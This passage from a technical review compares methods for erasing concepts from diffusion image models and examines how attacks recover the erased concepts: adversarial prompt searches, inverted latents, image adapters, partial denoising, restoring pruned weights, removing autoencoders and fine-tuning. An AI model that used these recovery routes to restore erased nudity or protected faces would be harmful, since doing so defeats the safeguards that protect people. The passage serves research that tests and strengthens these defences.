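The two papers' rates are not directly comparable, but ESD appears in both and gives an idea of the difference. Its success rates are 14 to 18 points higher in Chavhan and colleagues' paper for nudity and for each of the four objects, so their version of the test seems to be harsher. Adding 18 points to P-ESD's 14% would still give only 32%, about half of ConceptPrune's rate. (The correction is rough. For UCE, the difference between the papers ranges from 7 to 42 points.)

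That leaves ConceptPrune's choice of weights as a likely cause. It selects fewer weights for nudity than for styles and objects, and it edits only one matrix in each feed-forward layer, while P-ESD can prune anywhere outside cross-attention. The model must still be able to draw people after nudity is removed. Many of the weights that shape a body presumably respond about as strongly to clothed people as to nude ones, so ConceptPrune's comparison with reference prompts would tend to leave them in place. Adversarial text might then produce nudity through the remaining weights. Removing more weights and repeating the test would show how much of the problem comes from pruning too little.

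### SAeUron's minimal drop and its large one

Two tests of SAeUron against the UnlearnDiffAtk attack seem to conflict. In 2025, Cywiński and Deja reported that the attack only slightly reduced SAeUron's unlearning accuracy (UA) but greatly reduced that of competing methods, and they concluded that those methods mostly mask concepts. In the 2026 SAEmnesia paper, Cassano and colleagues reported that the same attack reduced SAeUron's UA from 83.7% to 34.2%.

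The two papers used the same attack settings but tested different concepts. The minimal drop in SAeUron appears to be for styles, since Cywiński and Deja treat objects separately in an appendix, where they write that UA "drops significantly under attack". The two papers therefore agree about objects, although they used different multipliers. The average was about −12 in the first SAeUron preprint and −21 in the SAEmnesia paper, and the multiplier for towers went from −1 to −20. The broad claim in SAeUron's abstract that the method blocks unwanted content "even under adversarial attack" is not justified, because the evidence for it comes from styles, where the method is strongest.

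Cywiński and Deja argue that the objects don't really come back. SAeUron removes an object without putting another in its place, but the benchmark's classifier still has to choose one of 20 labels, so its choice becomes largely random. UnlearnDiffAtk checks the picture again after each change to the text, and a single lucky label counts as a success. If each check had an independent 5% chance of hitting the erased object, 20 checks would produce at least one hit with probability

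$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

Successive pictures resemble each other, so the real effect would be smaller, but the objection is still serious. As further evidence, the average CLIP similarity between the picture and the object's name rose only slightly, from 0.2329 before the attack to 0.2403 after a successful one.

Without the similarity for pictures that do contain the object, that comparison can't show whether a rise of 0.007 is trivial. An average can also hide a minority of pictures in which the object has plainly returned. The true recovery rate for objects is probably lower than the fall in UA implies, but it is hard to say by how much.

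These results also can't be compared with ConceptPrune's object results, which were scored by a classifier with 1,000 labels, where matches by chance are much rarer, and come from a different version of the model.

### Do labels or patch replacement help?

SAEmnesia, with its one labelled feature per concept, loses less than SAeUron. In *Look But Don't Touch*, Cassano and colleagues also tested patch embedding replacement (PER), which copies other patches over a detected object, with both autoencoders under the same attack:

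| UA on objects | Before | After | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 83.7% | 34.2% | 49.5 |
| SAeUron's features with PER | 84.6% | 28.3% | 56.3 |
| SAEmnesia | 97.6% | 57.5% | 40.1 |
| SAEmnesia's features with PER | 91.1% | 56.2% | 34.9 |

PER starts 6.5 points lower than plain SAEmnesia and ends 1.3 points lower. The paper counts the smaller drop in the last row as an improvement, but the drop is smaller only because PER started lower. With SAeUron's features, PER makes the results worse. Marking a wider border around each detected patch doesn't help either, with final accuracies of 28.8% and 54.6%.

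Replacing suppression with PER hardly changes the accuracy after the attack, even though PER removes most of SAeUron's artifacts. Adversarial text therefore probably doesn't succeed mainly because the classifier is guessing at grey blobs. The choice of autoencoder matters much more. With PER in both cases, switching from SAeUron's features to SAEmnesia's raises the final UA by 28 points. This suggests that the weak point is detection, the step that suppression and PER have in common.

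Ring-A-Bell barely affected either autoencoder. UA on objects fell from 82.0% to 79.5% for SAeUron and from 97.5% to 97.0% for SAEmnesia. Nearly all of SAEmnesia's lead existed before the attack, although Cassano and colleagues take the result as confirmation that its greater robustness extends to black-box attacks. They had to create new prompts for objects because the original test covers nudity and artistic styles. Their comparison doesn't include a method known to be fragile, such as UCE, so the prompts may have been too weak to bring objects back.

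### How a concept can get past its features

SAeUron edits a selected feature only where it is active and above its average. A concept can therefore remain when that feature is weak or when 32 other features are stronger.

A simplified example with two directions shows how a concept can be present while its feature is weak. Let the selected cat feature measure only the first coordinate of an activation, with a threshold of 0.5, and let later layers judge how cat-like the activation is from

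$$s = 0.6\,x_1 + 0.8\,x_2$$

An ordinary prompt for a cat produces the activation (3, 4), so $s$ is 5. The feature's strength is 3, which is above the threshold, so suppression changes it to −6. This lowers $s$ to −0.4, and the cat disappears. If adversarial text instead produces (0.4, 5.95), the feature is below the threshold and SAeUron leaves the activation unchanged. The later layers still produce the cat because $s$ is still 5. A larger multiplier wouldn't help, because SAeUron applies it only when the feature is above the threshold.

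Small changes to a text can also alter SAE features in language models. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) replaced or added a single token in short texts and measured how the features changed in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3 8B. In their main experiment, they could switch off about 90% of the active features they targeted. When they aimed a change at the whole set of active features, only 20% to 30% of the original set remained.

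To check whether the text's meaning had simply changed, Li and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the language model's own activations to detect a broad property of the text, such as whether a request was harmful or a headline was about business. The classifiers missed this property at most 4.5 percentage points more often on the altered texts than on the originals, and in several cases no more often. The information was still in the model, but the SAE no longer represented it in the same way.

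This evidence is also incomplete, because the classifiers tested for one broad property per dataset, while the features that stopped activating could represent something narrower that the new token had actually removed. Li and colleagues also switched off some features with clear, consistent meanings, but they show these only as examples.

Ordinary rewording was far less harmful. When a language model replaced one word with a synonym, none of the selected features stopped activating, although the set of active features changed by about 30%. If image models behave similarly, SAE-based erasure should still work on normal paraphrases and fail mainly on adversarially optimised text.

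The experiments cover only text, so applying these findings to image models is an inference. Suppressing a feature is probably harder with SAeUron, which checks 256 positions at every denoising step, whereas Li and colleagues measured features at the end of a short text. The adversarial text would have to keep the feature weak at many of those positions, but it wouldn't have to suppress it completely, because any strength below the average escapes the edit.

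Recording how strongly SAeUron's selected features activate during successful attacks would directly test whether those attacks evade detection. They do if the activations stay below the features' thresholds while the object returns. If the activations are strong and the object still returns, suppression is failing for another reason, such as SAeUron not having selected features for every part of the concept.

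Pruning has no detection threshold to evade, so adversarial text can succeed only through the weights that remain. ConceptPrune's failure on nudity may therefore call for a better choice of weights to prune, while SAeUron's failure on objects may call for a more reliable detector.

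## Recovery through inverted latents and image prompts

Besides writing adversarial prompts, a user can try to recover an erased concept by starting generation from a latent that encodes a picture, or by supplying a picture as conditioning. An erasure meant to hold for any kind of input has to block these routes too, and it can do so only if the signal from the latent or picture passes through the part of the network that the developer edited.

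### Which inputs pass through the edit

| Edited part | Text prompt | Learned embedding | Image adapter | Starting latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text encoder | yes | only if it enters as a word | no | no |
| Key and value matrices of cross-attention | yes | yes | no | no |
| Feed-forward weights | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| SAE at a block's output | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A starting latent passes through the cross-attention layers but supplies only the queries. The key and value matrices process the text, so editing them has almost no effect when the prompt is empty and contains nothing that evokes the concept.

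Image adapters avoid the edited matrices in a different way. The best-known one is IP-Adapter, which researchers at Tencent released in 2023. An image encoder summarises the picture, and a small trained network turns the summary into a few vectors that resemble text tokens. Every cross-attention layer gets an extra pair of key and value matrices for these vectors, and adds the two results:

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V + \lambda\,\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK'^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V'$$

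$K$ and $V$ come from the text as usual, $K'$ and $V'$ come from the picture, and $\lambda$ sets the picture's weight. Training changes only the added parts, so people can attach the adapter to other models with the same base. UCE rewrites the matrices that produce $K$ and $V$ but not the ones that produce $K'$ and $V'$. A picture of a church should therefore give a UCE-edited model much the same information about churches as the original model gets.

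The sum then goes to the feed-forward layer and the block's output, where ConceptPrune and SAeUron make their edits. A "yes" in the table means only that the edit can act on the signal. The signal may rely on weights that ConceptPrune kept, or fail to activate the features that SAeUron selected.

### M-ErasureBench

M-ErasureBench provides the best evidence on how the channels compare. Weng and colleagues tested ESD, UCE and Receler (a fine-tuning method that trains against adversarial prompts) on ten everyday classes such as cats, ships and trucks. The table gives concept reproduction rates (CRR), with embeddings and latents computed on either the erased model (white-box) or an ordinary one (black-box).

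| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Learned embedding, white-box | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Learned embedding, black-box | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Inverted latent, empty prompt, white-box | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |
| Inverted latent, empty prompt, black-box | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Inverted latent, concept named, white-box | 57.5% | 91.2% | 59.7% |
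| Inverted latent, concept named, black-box | 39.5% | 34.7% | 28.0% |

Receler's training helps against adversarial text prompts, under which its CRR was 14.8%, practically the same as for plain prompts. It loses this advantage with inverted latents and an empty prompt.

Naming the erased concept makes it less likely to appear, the opposite of a generator's normal behavior. In the black-box setting, where the latent is computed on the original model, UCE's rate falls from 95.2% with an empty prompt to 34.7% with the object's name. The erasure hardly operates unless the prompt contains the name. With an empty prompt, UCE's rate is nearly the same whether the latent is computed on the original model or the edited one. This is expected from the table of edit locations, because a UCE-edited model is close to the original when it has no words to process. ESD's empty-prompt rate drops from 92.9%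 with a latent from the edited model to 57.3% with one from the original, presumably because its fine-tuning also changed how the network treats the latent when there is no text.

The surrogate need not be the same version of Stable Diffusion as the erased model. With latents from version 1.5 and erased models based on version 1.4, the rates were 89.9% for ESD, 78.1% for UCE and 90.5% for Receler. These rates are higher than with a matching surrogate for ESD and Receler but not for UCE, although Weng and colleagues describe the increase as consistent. They suggest that mismatched latents fall outside the region where the erasure learned to act. If so, an erasure can fail on inputs that differ only slightly from the ones the developer used to build it.

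Weng and colleagues also propose a defence, IRECE (Inference-time Robustness Enhancement for Concept Erasure). At one step of generation, it uses cross-attention maps to find the positions that match the concept's name, and replaces the latent there with fresh noise:

$$x^{*} = (1 - M) \odot x + M \odot \xi$$

$M$ is 1 at the marked positions and 0 elsewhere, and $\xi$ is the noise. The erased model then has to fill the gap by itself. IRECE resembles patch replacement, but it changes the latent and finds the object with attention maps instead of SAE features.

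In the white-box test with an empty prompt, IRECE reduced the rate to 35% for ESD, 54% for UCE and 42% for Receler. These are drops of 40 to 58 percentage points, compared with "up to 40%" in the abstract. All three rates are still well above those for plain text, and they vary a lot between classes. With ESD, the detector found trucks in 9% of pictures and cars in 63%. IRECE also needs a model that can link the concept's name to the concept. In the black-box setting it takes the maps from an unedited Stable Diffusion, so whoever runs the defence has to keep a copy of the model that erasure was supposed to replace.

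### Inversion without any text

*TINA* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that uses an empty prompt throughout. Inversion moves from a picture towards noise, and each step requires the network's noise prediction for the latent being computed. That latent isn't available yet, so standard inversion uses the prediction for the previous one. Without a prompt to guide the network, the small errors from this shortcut accumulate until the final latent no longer reproduces the picture properly. TINA refines each latent until it agrees with the rule that generation uses to go from noise to a picture.

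The refinement makes a large difference. When Xiang and colleagues tested an ESD model that had erased tench, the fish returned in 70% of attempts with enough refinement, 46% with too little, and 30% with standard inversion guided by the concept's name.

The same group then developed a stricter version. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TINA+*, tested twelve erasure methods, with eight methods for each of the concepts below. The target pictures came from the original Stable Diffusion 1.4. UnlearnDiffAtk, the adversarial text search, was the strongest text-based test on average:

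| Erased concept | UnlearnDiffAtk, average success | TINA+, average success | TINA+, range over methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 57.5% | 91.7% | 74–100% |
| Van Gogh's style | 46.9% | 66.8% | 46–74% |
| Church | 49.8% | 89.5% | 78–94% |
| Garbage truck | 39.3% | 79.3% | 66–90% |
| Parachute | 56.8% | 88.5% | 80–94% |
| Tench | 32.3% | 75.0% | 64–82% |

The contrast is greatest for methods designed to resist text-based attacks. After STEREO, which searches for adversarial prompts while it erases, was used to remove three celebrities' faces, five text-based tests recovered the faces in 0% of attempts. TINA+ recovered them in 94%, 46% and 64% of attempts. TINA+ also works on PixArt, a diffusion transformer. After Xiang and colleagues used ESD to erase parachutes from PixArt, ordinary prompts produced no parachutes in 50 attempts, while TINA+ produced 42.

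The twelve methods include neither ConceptPrune nor any method that suppresses SAE features. The most similar are SalUn, which fine-tunes the weights that a saliency map picks out, and Scissorhands, which resets the weights most sensitive to the unwanted data and then retrains the model. Against Scissorhands, the text attack UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded in only 4% of attempts for churches, 6% for garbage trucks and tench, and 24% for parachutes, while TINA+, which uses inverted latents, succeeded in 80% to 90%. A method that selects weights throughout the network can thus resist text attacks well and still fail against latents. However, Scissorhands retrains the weights it resets, while ConceptPrune leaves its pruned weights at zero.

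Forget-Me-Not, an early method that weakens attention to the concept, barely resists text prompts, and UnlearnDiffAtk recovered churches from it in 98% of attempts. Yet TINA+ recovered churches at suspiciously similar rates from Forget-Me-Not (92%) and Scissorhands (90%). Either both methods leave the same knowledge behind, or the TINA+ test largely measures something other than erasure.

### A random network can reproduce the picture too

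Xiang and colleagues found a reason to worry about the second possibility. They ran inversion on a U-Net with random weights, which has never learned anything, and counted how often the classifier recognised the target:

| Test on the random network | Van Gogh's style | A celebrity's face |
|---|---|---|
| Standard inversion | 48% | 86% |
| TINA | 60% | 88% |
| TINA, starting from a slightly noised picture | 28% | 60% |
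| TINA+ | 0% | 0% |

By the original criterion, a network of random numbers "remembers" the celebrity in 88% of cases.

A simple extreme case shows how this can happen. Suppose a network predicts zero noise for every input. Let $\bar\alpha_t$ be the share of the picture's signal (in squared terms) that the noise schedule leaves at step $t$, which falls from 1 to nearly 0. Inversion then does nothing but shrink the picture's latent $z_0$:

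$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\; z_0$$

Generation scales the picture back up by the same factors that inversion used to scale it down, which recovers it perfectly. The supposed starting noise was a faint copy of the picture. More generally, generation subtracts what inversion added, so even nonsensical predictions can cancel out.

TINA+ detects this by checking the size of the latent. Real noising shrinks the picture but adds noise, so the expected squared length at step $t$ is

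$$m_t = \bar\alpha_t \lVert z_0 \rVert^2 + (1-\bar\alpha_t)\,D$$

where $D$ is the number of entries in the latent, 16,384 for Stable Diffusion 1.4. The score is the distance from this value in standard deviations:

$$r_t = \frac{\lVert z_t \rVert^2 - m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}}, \qquad v_t = 2(1-\bar\alpha_t)\left[(1-\bar\alpha_t)\,D + 2\bar\alpha_t \lVert z_0 \rVert^2\right]$$

If a picture's latent has a squared length of 12,000, proper noising to the point where $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.5 should bring that to about 14,192, with a standard deviation of 142. The network that predicts zero noise would have shrunk it to 6,000, which is 58 standard deviations too low. TINA+ penalises anything more than ten standard deviations below the expected value, so the search has to find another path. On the random network, the paths it found no longer led to a recognisable picture. On the trained model, the latents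 stayed within the limit and the constraint made little difference.

This control rules out the crudest kind of copying, which makes the test better than those without one. M-ErasureBench uses standard inversion with no such control, so its rates above 90% show that the erased models can output the object, but not that they still contain information about its appearance.

The constraint doesn't rule out other explanations. It checks only the overall size of the latent, so a picture could still be hidden in a latent of normal length. A random network is also a weak control, because it can't denoise anything. A better control would be a network trained to draw nearly everything except churches. Photo editors use inversion to reproduce pictures of people and objects that weren't in the model's training data, so a network trained on walls, windows and sky might well reproduce a church. If it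 did, a high TINA+ rate would show only that the erased model is still a good general denoiser. Researchers have already trained models without Monet's style to check other erasure measures, and those models would be a suitable control here.

Xiang and colleagues also examined activations inside the erased models. The latents they found for four objects looked like unstructured noise, but the activations these latents produced in the middle of the U-Net formed a separate cluster for each object. The researchers interpreted this as a sign that concept-related representations survive. However, each object came from a different erased model, so the clusters may partly reflect differences between the models. Activations for a church and a fish would also differ in any network that was reproducing them.

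Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, had tried another way of deciding what a reconstruction proves. They argued that a model has forgotten a picture only if no likely starting latent reproduces it well. They inverted pictures of six concepts on models edited with nine methods, using the pictures' captions as guidance, so their test is not text-free. To judge likelihood, they compared latents for the erased concept with latents for ordinary photographs:

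$$d = \frac{\text{distance of erased-concept latents from normal noise}}{\text{distance of ordinary-photo latents from normal noise}}$$

A successful erasure should give a large $d$. The largest value was 2.49, for parachutes erased with ESD, and many values were close to those of the unedited model. The pictures were recovered in good quality with every method.

Rusanovsky and colleagues' measure uses the same quantity as the TINA+ constraint, because the negative log-likelihood of a latent under a standard normal distribution is half its squared length plus a constant. They check it only at the end of the inversion. Two of their other findings fit the idea that inversion mostly copies the picture. Smooth pictures, such as parachutes against the sky, were reconstructed more accurately than brickwork or brushstrokes, and the same picture could be reached from latents based on many unrelated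 pictures. They conclude that erasing a concept completely may be intractable, but the result could also mean that inversion can encode almost any picture almost anywhere in the latent space.

The recovery rates also overstate the practical risk, because someone who recovers a picture by inversion already had it. An artist or a person depicted has more reason to fear new pictures, and reproducing an old one exactly is weak evidence of how easily the model would make new ones.

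### Unfinished pictures

A fairer test gives the erased model only part of a picture to complete. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, ran two such tests on ten objects and three artistic styles. In the partial denoising test, the original model carries out the first 5 or 10 of 50 steps and the erased model carries out the rest. In the in-painting test, the erased model fills a gap in a picture of the concept.

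The table combines these results with those from their tests of learned embeddings. Gradient ascent trains the model to be worse at generating the concept. Task Vector trains a copy to be better at generating it, then moves the original model's weights in the opposite direction. The in-painting figures are CLIP scores for the filled area, and all other figures are the share of pictures in which a classifier recognises the concept.

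| | Plain prompt | Learned embedding | After 5 steps | After 10 steps | In-painted area (CLIP) | Unrelated concepts recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | – | – | 78.0% | 78.0% | 29.5 | – |
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 26.9 | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 26.8 | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 23.9 | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 22.7 | 52.8% |
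| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 25.9 | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 24.8 | 52.2% |

(Lu and colleagues also ran the classifier on the whole in-painted picture, where every method scored between 62% and 69%. Much of the concept is still visible outside the gap, so those figures say little.)

These results differ greatly between methods, unlike the TINA+ rates. After 10 steps from the original model, UCE finishes a recognisable picture in 62% of cases and gradient ascent in 3%. An early layout is therefore not enough by itself to bring the concept back, and the result depends partly on the erased model. The low rate for gradient ascent also shows that erasure can hold against inputs other than text, although this method leaves only about half of the pictures of unrelated concepts recognisable.

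Lu and colleagues explain the differences with two mechanisms. In "guidance-based avoidance", the model steers away from the concept when prompted for it but can still generate it. UCE and both versions of ESD behave this way. In "destruction-based removal", the model becomes unlikely to generate the concept whatever the prompt, which is how gradient ascent behaves. Task Vector doesn't fit cleanly into either category, because it resists recovery through embeddings and partial denoising but still fills gaps in Van Gogh's *Starry Night* convincingly.

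The comparison of ESD-x and ESD-u is the most relevant to pruning and SAEs because the two methods share a training target, but ESD-x edits cross-attention and ESD-u edits the other layers. ESD-u does better in every test in the table, while recognition of unrelated concepts is nearly the same for both. Its advantage is largest for learned embeddings and for images that the original model has already processed for 10 steps. Editing outside the text mapping seems to help against inputs other than text, though ESD-u still generates the concept in about a third of cases.

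*What Remains After Concept Erasure?* provides similar evidence from inside the network. Its audit added directions from the original model's SAE features to the erased model's activations, leaving the prompt and weights unchanged. Cats returned in 74% of cases after ESD-x but in 10% after ESD-u. For fire hydrants the rates were 69% and 18%, and for nudity 71% and 48%. Bicycles returned every time after either method. Random directions of the same strength almost never restored the concept in these models. The figures report the better result from two ways of choosing where to intervene, so they are biased towards recovery.

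The paper notes that this does not prove the erased model retained the concept. The added directions carry information about the concept from the original model, and the erased model may be using that information to generate the cat. The same objection applies to partial denoising and, even more strongly, to inversion.

Lu and colleagues also ran a probe that supplies no image. It adds extra noise at each generation step to widen the search, then keeps the result that best matches the concept. The classifier recognised the concept in 31% of cases for ESD-x, 28% for ESD-u and 22% for UCE. Choosing the best of several attempts raises these rates, but the concept must have come from the model this time, because the only other input was a prompt that normally fails to produce it.

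### What this predicts for ConceptPrune and SAeUron

None of these evaluations includes ConceptPrune, SAeUron or their successors, and none uses an image adapter. Chavhan and colleagues tested robustness only with text, and the UnlearnDiffAtk test of SAeUron also uses only text. Tests of newer methods often have the same limits. *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues, 2026) edits the key and value matrices and checks robustness with an adversarial prompt search and a learned embedding, both of which pass through the edited matrices.

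White-box inversion should succeed against ConceptPrune. If a random network can reproduce a picture, so can a working network that has lost 0.12% of its weights. The stricter TINA+ would probably succeed as well, because a pruned model still denoises normally and its latents should have normal lengths. A high success rate would give very little information about how much the pruning had removed.

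SAeUron's result is harder to predict. Its edits distort the noise prediction wherever the selected features are strong. If inversion and generation distort it in the same way, the distortions cancel and the picture returns. But SAeUron acts only on features above a threshold, so a tiny difference between the two runs can put a feature above the threshold in one and below it in the other. With multipliers as large as −30, the error would be considerable. SAeUron could therefore do well on this test because it is hard to run backwards, whether or not knowledge of the concept remains in the model.

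Tests that use image prompts, partial denoising or latents from an unedited model would be more informative, because inversion can't adapt to the edit in these cases. Pruning and SAeUron should both do better than UCE on these tests, because zeroed feed-forward weights stay zero whatever the input, and SAeUron's features show which object is forming even with an empty prompt. The results for ESD-u also support this prediction, but each method might still fail for specific reasons.

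ConceptPrune chooses which weights to prune from the first 10 of 50 denoising steps, and partial denoising can hand the image to the pruned model right after those steps. The pruned weights are still zero, but the remaining steps refine a shape that already exists, and ConceptPrune never measured which weights do that. An inverted latent has a similar effect from the first step. ESD-u does not restrict its training to the early steps, yet the concept was still recognisable in 37% of its images after a 10-step handover. ConceptPrune could plausibly do worse.

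SAeUron selects features for every step, so it does not have this weakness. Its main problem is that it edits only one block. When Cywiński and Deja bypassed individual blocks, objects remained visible each time, and an image adapter feeds the picture into every cross-attention layer, including those after the edited block. Text also enters at all of these layers, so SAeUron's results on ordinary prompts already reflect part of this limitation. But a photograph of a cat conveys details that the word "cat" does not, such as the colour of the fur and the shape of the ears, and later blocks could use these details to restore what the SAE suppressed.

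SAeUron's thresholds may also miss concepts introduced by image prompts, because they are averages from text-prompted runs, in which guidance pushes the picture strongly towards the concept. A cat introduced by an image prompt with a low weight might activate the same features too weakly to reach the thresholds, and SAeUron would not remove it. M-ErasureBench found a comparable result with ESD, which latents from a slightly different model bypassed more often than latents from a matching one.

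In-painting is probably the hardest case for both methods. If the picture shows the front half of a dog, self-attention can carry its colour and texture into the gap, and ConceptPrune leaves the self-attention layers untouched. SAeUron might detect the visible half and suppress it, but the user's picture supplies that half anyway. SAeUron's success depends on whether the dog's features inside the gap become strong enough to detect before the neighbouring patches fill it with fur.

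## What someone who holds the weights can undo

At the end of the ConceptPrune paper, Chavhan and colleagues call the method permanent and write that developers could release pruned models "without the risk of adversaries simply removing rewriting safeguards". Some safeguards rewrite the tokens of a prompt, and anyone who runs the model can delete that step. Pruning avoids that particular risk because it adds no such step. But someone who has the weights can also change them or add new ones, and the paper tests neither.

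Zeroing a weight is permanent only for people who don't have the old value. Yang and colleagues also use pruning, and they describe their erasure as recoverable because the developer can keep the original model and store only a small mask. Most of the experiments below use early versions of Stable Diffusion, whose original weights are public, so anyone who wants an erased concept can download the unedited model. The results therefore matter mainly for developers who release only the erased version.

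### Clues in the zeroed weights

ConceptPrune sets the weights it removes to zero, and trained weights are almost never exactly zero, so the removed ones are easy to find in the file. In March 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported in *Roots Beneath the Cut* that the positions of these weights reveal enough about the erased concept to partly restore it without any data or training. They assumed full access to the pruned model but not to the removed weights' original values. Their experiments used the 12 object classes from their rerun of ConceptPrune.

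Restoration took seven minutes and raised average accuracy on the erased classes from 8% to 54%, compared with over 90% before pruning. A baseline borrowed from research on language models reached only 12%, and nearly all of its gain came from the French horn class.

The average covers a wide range of results. The classifier recognised starfish in 80% of pictures and parachutes in 71%, but gas pumps in 31% and French horns in 26%. These figures come from one setting of the method, and the best setting differs between concepts. With another setting, the recognition rate for golf balls rose from 56% to 75%, while the rate for churches fell from about 63% to 12%. Someone who tunes the method for one concept could therefore do better than someone using the same setting for every concept.

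Recognition of the other objects also recovered from 80% to 91%, close to the original 93%. Many of the pruned weights had evidently contributed to generating those objects.

For artistic styles, the average CLIP similarity between picture and prompt rose from 0.25 to 0.30, close to the original model's 0.31. The share of pictures that matched the prompt less well than the original model's fell from 82% to 51%, about chance level. Monet was an exception, at 76%. FID on COCO captions improved from 21.45 to 18.93, so the restored models also produced better pictures in general.

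The results for explicit content are weaker than the paper's main text implies, and some of its figures appear to be misprints. It gives the original model's detections on the I2P, MMA and Ring-A-Bell prompts as 461, 57 and 22, and the pruned model's as 74, 57 and 22. Pruning would then have had no effect on two of the three sets. The appendix has more plausible numbers:

| Prompt set | Original model | Pruned model | Restored model, range over three settings |
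|---|---|---|---|
| I2P (4,703 prompts) | 461 | 74 | 50–120 |
| MMA (1,000 prompts) | 785 | 57 | 136–173 |
| Ring-A-Bell (101 prompts) | 101 | 22 | 23–53 |

Zhang and colleagues write that detections increased substantially on all three sets. On I2P, the count rose substantially with only one setting, hardly changed with another, and fell below the pruned model's with the third. Even the highest counts on I2P and MMA are about a quarter of the original counts, so nudity came back much less than objects did.

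The paper also applies the method to the weights that Scissorhands and SalUn pick out, and accuracy on erased classes rises from 21% to 66% and 68% respectively. Zhang and colleagues conclude that restoration works however the weights were manipulated, once their positions are known. That condition matters because the experiment zeroed the selected weights, whereas Scissorhands and SalUn retrain them and leave no zeros to mark their positions.

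Their method also assumes that the person restoring the concept already knows what it is. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* that comparing an edited model with its public base model can reveal this. They identified the erased concepts and estimated their number within seconds, without generating a picture. Someone with the base model has no need to restore anything, but if a developer quietly erases a few people's faces to protect their privacy, the comparison could reveal who asked for protection.

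### Hiding the cut

Zhang and colleagues propose filling the pruned positions with small random numbers instead of zeros. They draw these numbers from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, because the trained weights in a layer roughly follow such a distribution. The method requires no retraining.

How well this hides the cut depends on the spread (standard deviation) of the replacements. Let $\alpha$ be the share of weights that the developer changed, $\sigma_M$ the spread of the replacements and $\sigma_U$ the spread of the unmodified weights. If someone picks a weight whose value lies between $-w$ and $w$, the probability that it is a changed one is

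$$p(w) = \frac{\alpha\,\text{erf}\!\left(\frac{w}{\sqrt2\,\sigma_M}\right)}{\alpha\,\text{erf}\!\left(\frac{w}{\sqrt2\,\sigma_M}\right) + (1-\alpha)\,\text{erf}\!\left(\frac{w}{\sqrt2\,\sigma_U}\right)}$$

Each error function, erf, gives the share of a bell curve that falls inside the window.

Suppose a layer has 10,000 weights and the developer changed 2% of them. The unchanged weights have a spread of 0.04, and the window covers values within 0.001 of zero. If the replacements have a spread of 0.001, about 137 of the 200 changed weights fall inside the window, along with about 195 of the 9,800 unchanged ones, so a weight in the window has a 41% chance of having been changed. If the replacements have a spread of 0.02, only about eight of them fall inside, and the chance drops to 4%. A weight picked at random has a 2% chance, so in this second case the window is little help in finding the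 changed weights.

Too large a spread damages the model, because the replacements are random and large ones add noise to every picture. In the tests, small replacements left accuracy on erased and preserved classes close to the levels after ordinary pruning, but large ones degraded both. At the largest spread tested, accuracy on the erased classes fell to 2%, mostly because the model had stopped drawing properly rather than because erasure had improved.

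When Zhang and colleagues ran their restoration method on defended models, accuracy on the erased classes reached only 6% with the smallest replacements and 11% with much larger ones. The 6% is suspicious because, by their own formula, the smallest replacements are the easiest to find, so the defence should have been weakest there. The paper is inconsistent about whether the tested values are variances or standard deviations, but with the weights in the example, the smallest replacements would be fairly easy to find if they are variances and almost impossible to miss if they are standard deviations. Perhaps the restoration method only looked for exact zeros. A convincing test would give the method the best available guess at which positions were changed.

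The fill also offers no cover against someone who has the original weights, because every replaced weight still differs from its old value.

### Removing the autoencoder

SAeUron is much easier to undo than pruning because it doesn't change the base model's weights. Anyone who has the files can run the model without the autoencoder and get the original behavior, with no restoration method and no loss of quality. The same is true of patch replacement and of methods that use an SAE to edit the text encoder's output. Releasing the autoencoder may even help someone who wants the concept, since it includes directions that represent it. Cywiński and Deja acknowledge that people could misuse their method to promote unwanted content.

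Papers on language models describe the same limitation. *CRISP* (2025) points out that interventions during generation leave the underlying knowledge intact, which limits their use for openly released models, and *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) makes a similar criticism. *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) accepts the limitation and treats unlearning as a form of access control, using an SAE to detect when to intervene.

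SAeUron can also fairly be called access control. It can protect an online service where users send prompts and receive pictures, because the operator decides what runs. The operator could also filter the finished pictures, but SAeUron has the advantage of returning a usable picture without the concept. On a user's own computer, it protects only against generating the concept by accident.

A developer can avoid the removable module by using SAE features to guide edits to the weights themselves. CRISP does this for language models, and PEAK does it for Stable Diffusion. As with any edited weights, further training might undo these changes.

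### Erased concepts return after fine-tuning

People fine-tune openly released image models all the time, usually to add a style or a particular subject. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, found that this can bring back an erased concept even when the new pictures don't show it. They erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then fine-tuned it on pictures of other celebrities. In a separate experiment, they erased cars, ships and birds and fine-tuned on other objects. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concepts, for five of the seven methods they tested:

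| | Celebrities, before | Celebrities, after | Objects, before | Objects, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% | 19.2% | 99.0% |
| Scissorhands | 7.5% | 89.3% | 39.9% | 99.9% |
| SalUn | 36.3% | 93.9% | 83.1% | 91.3% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% | 4.5% | 3.3% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 3.0% |

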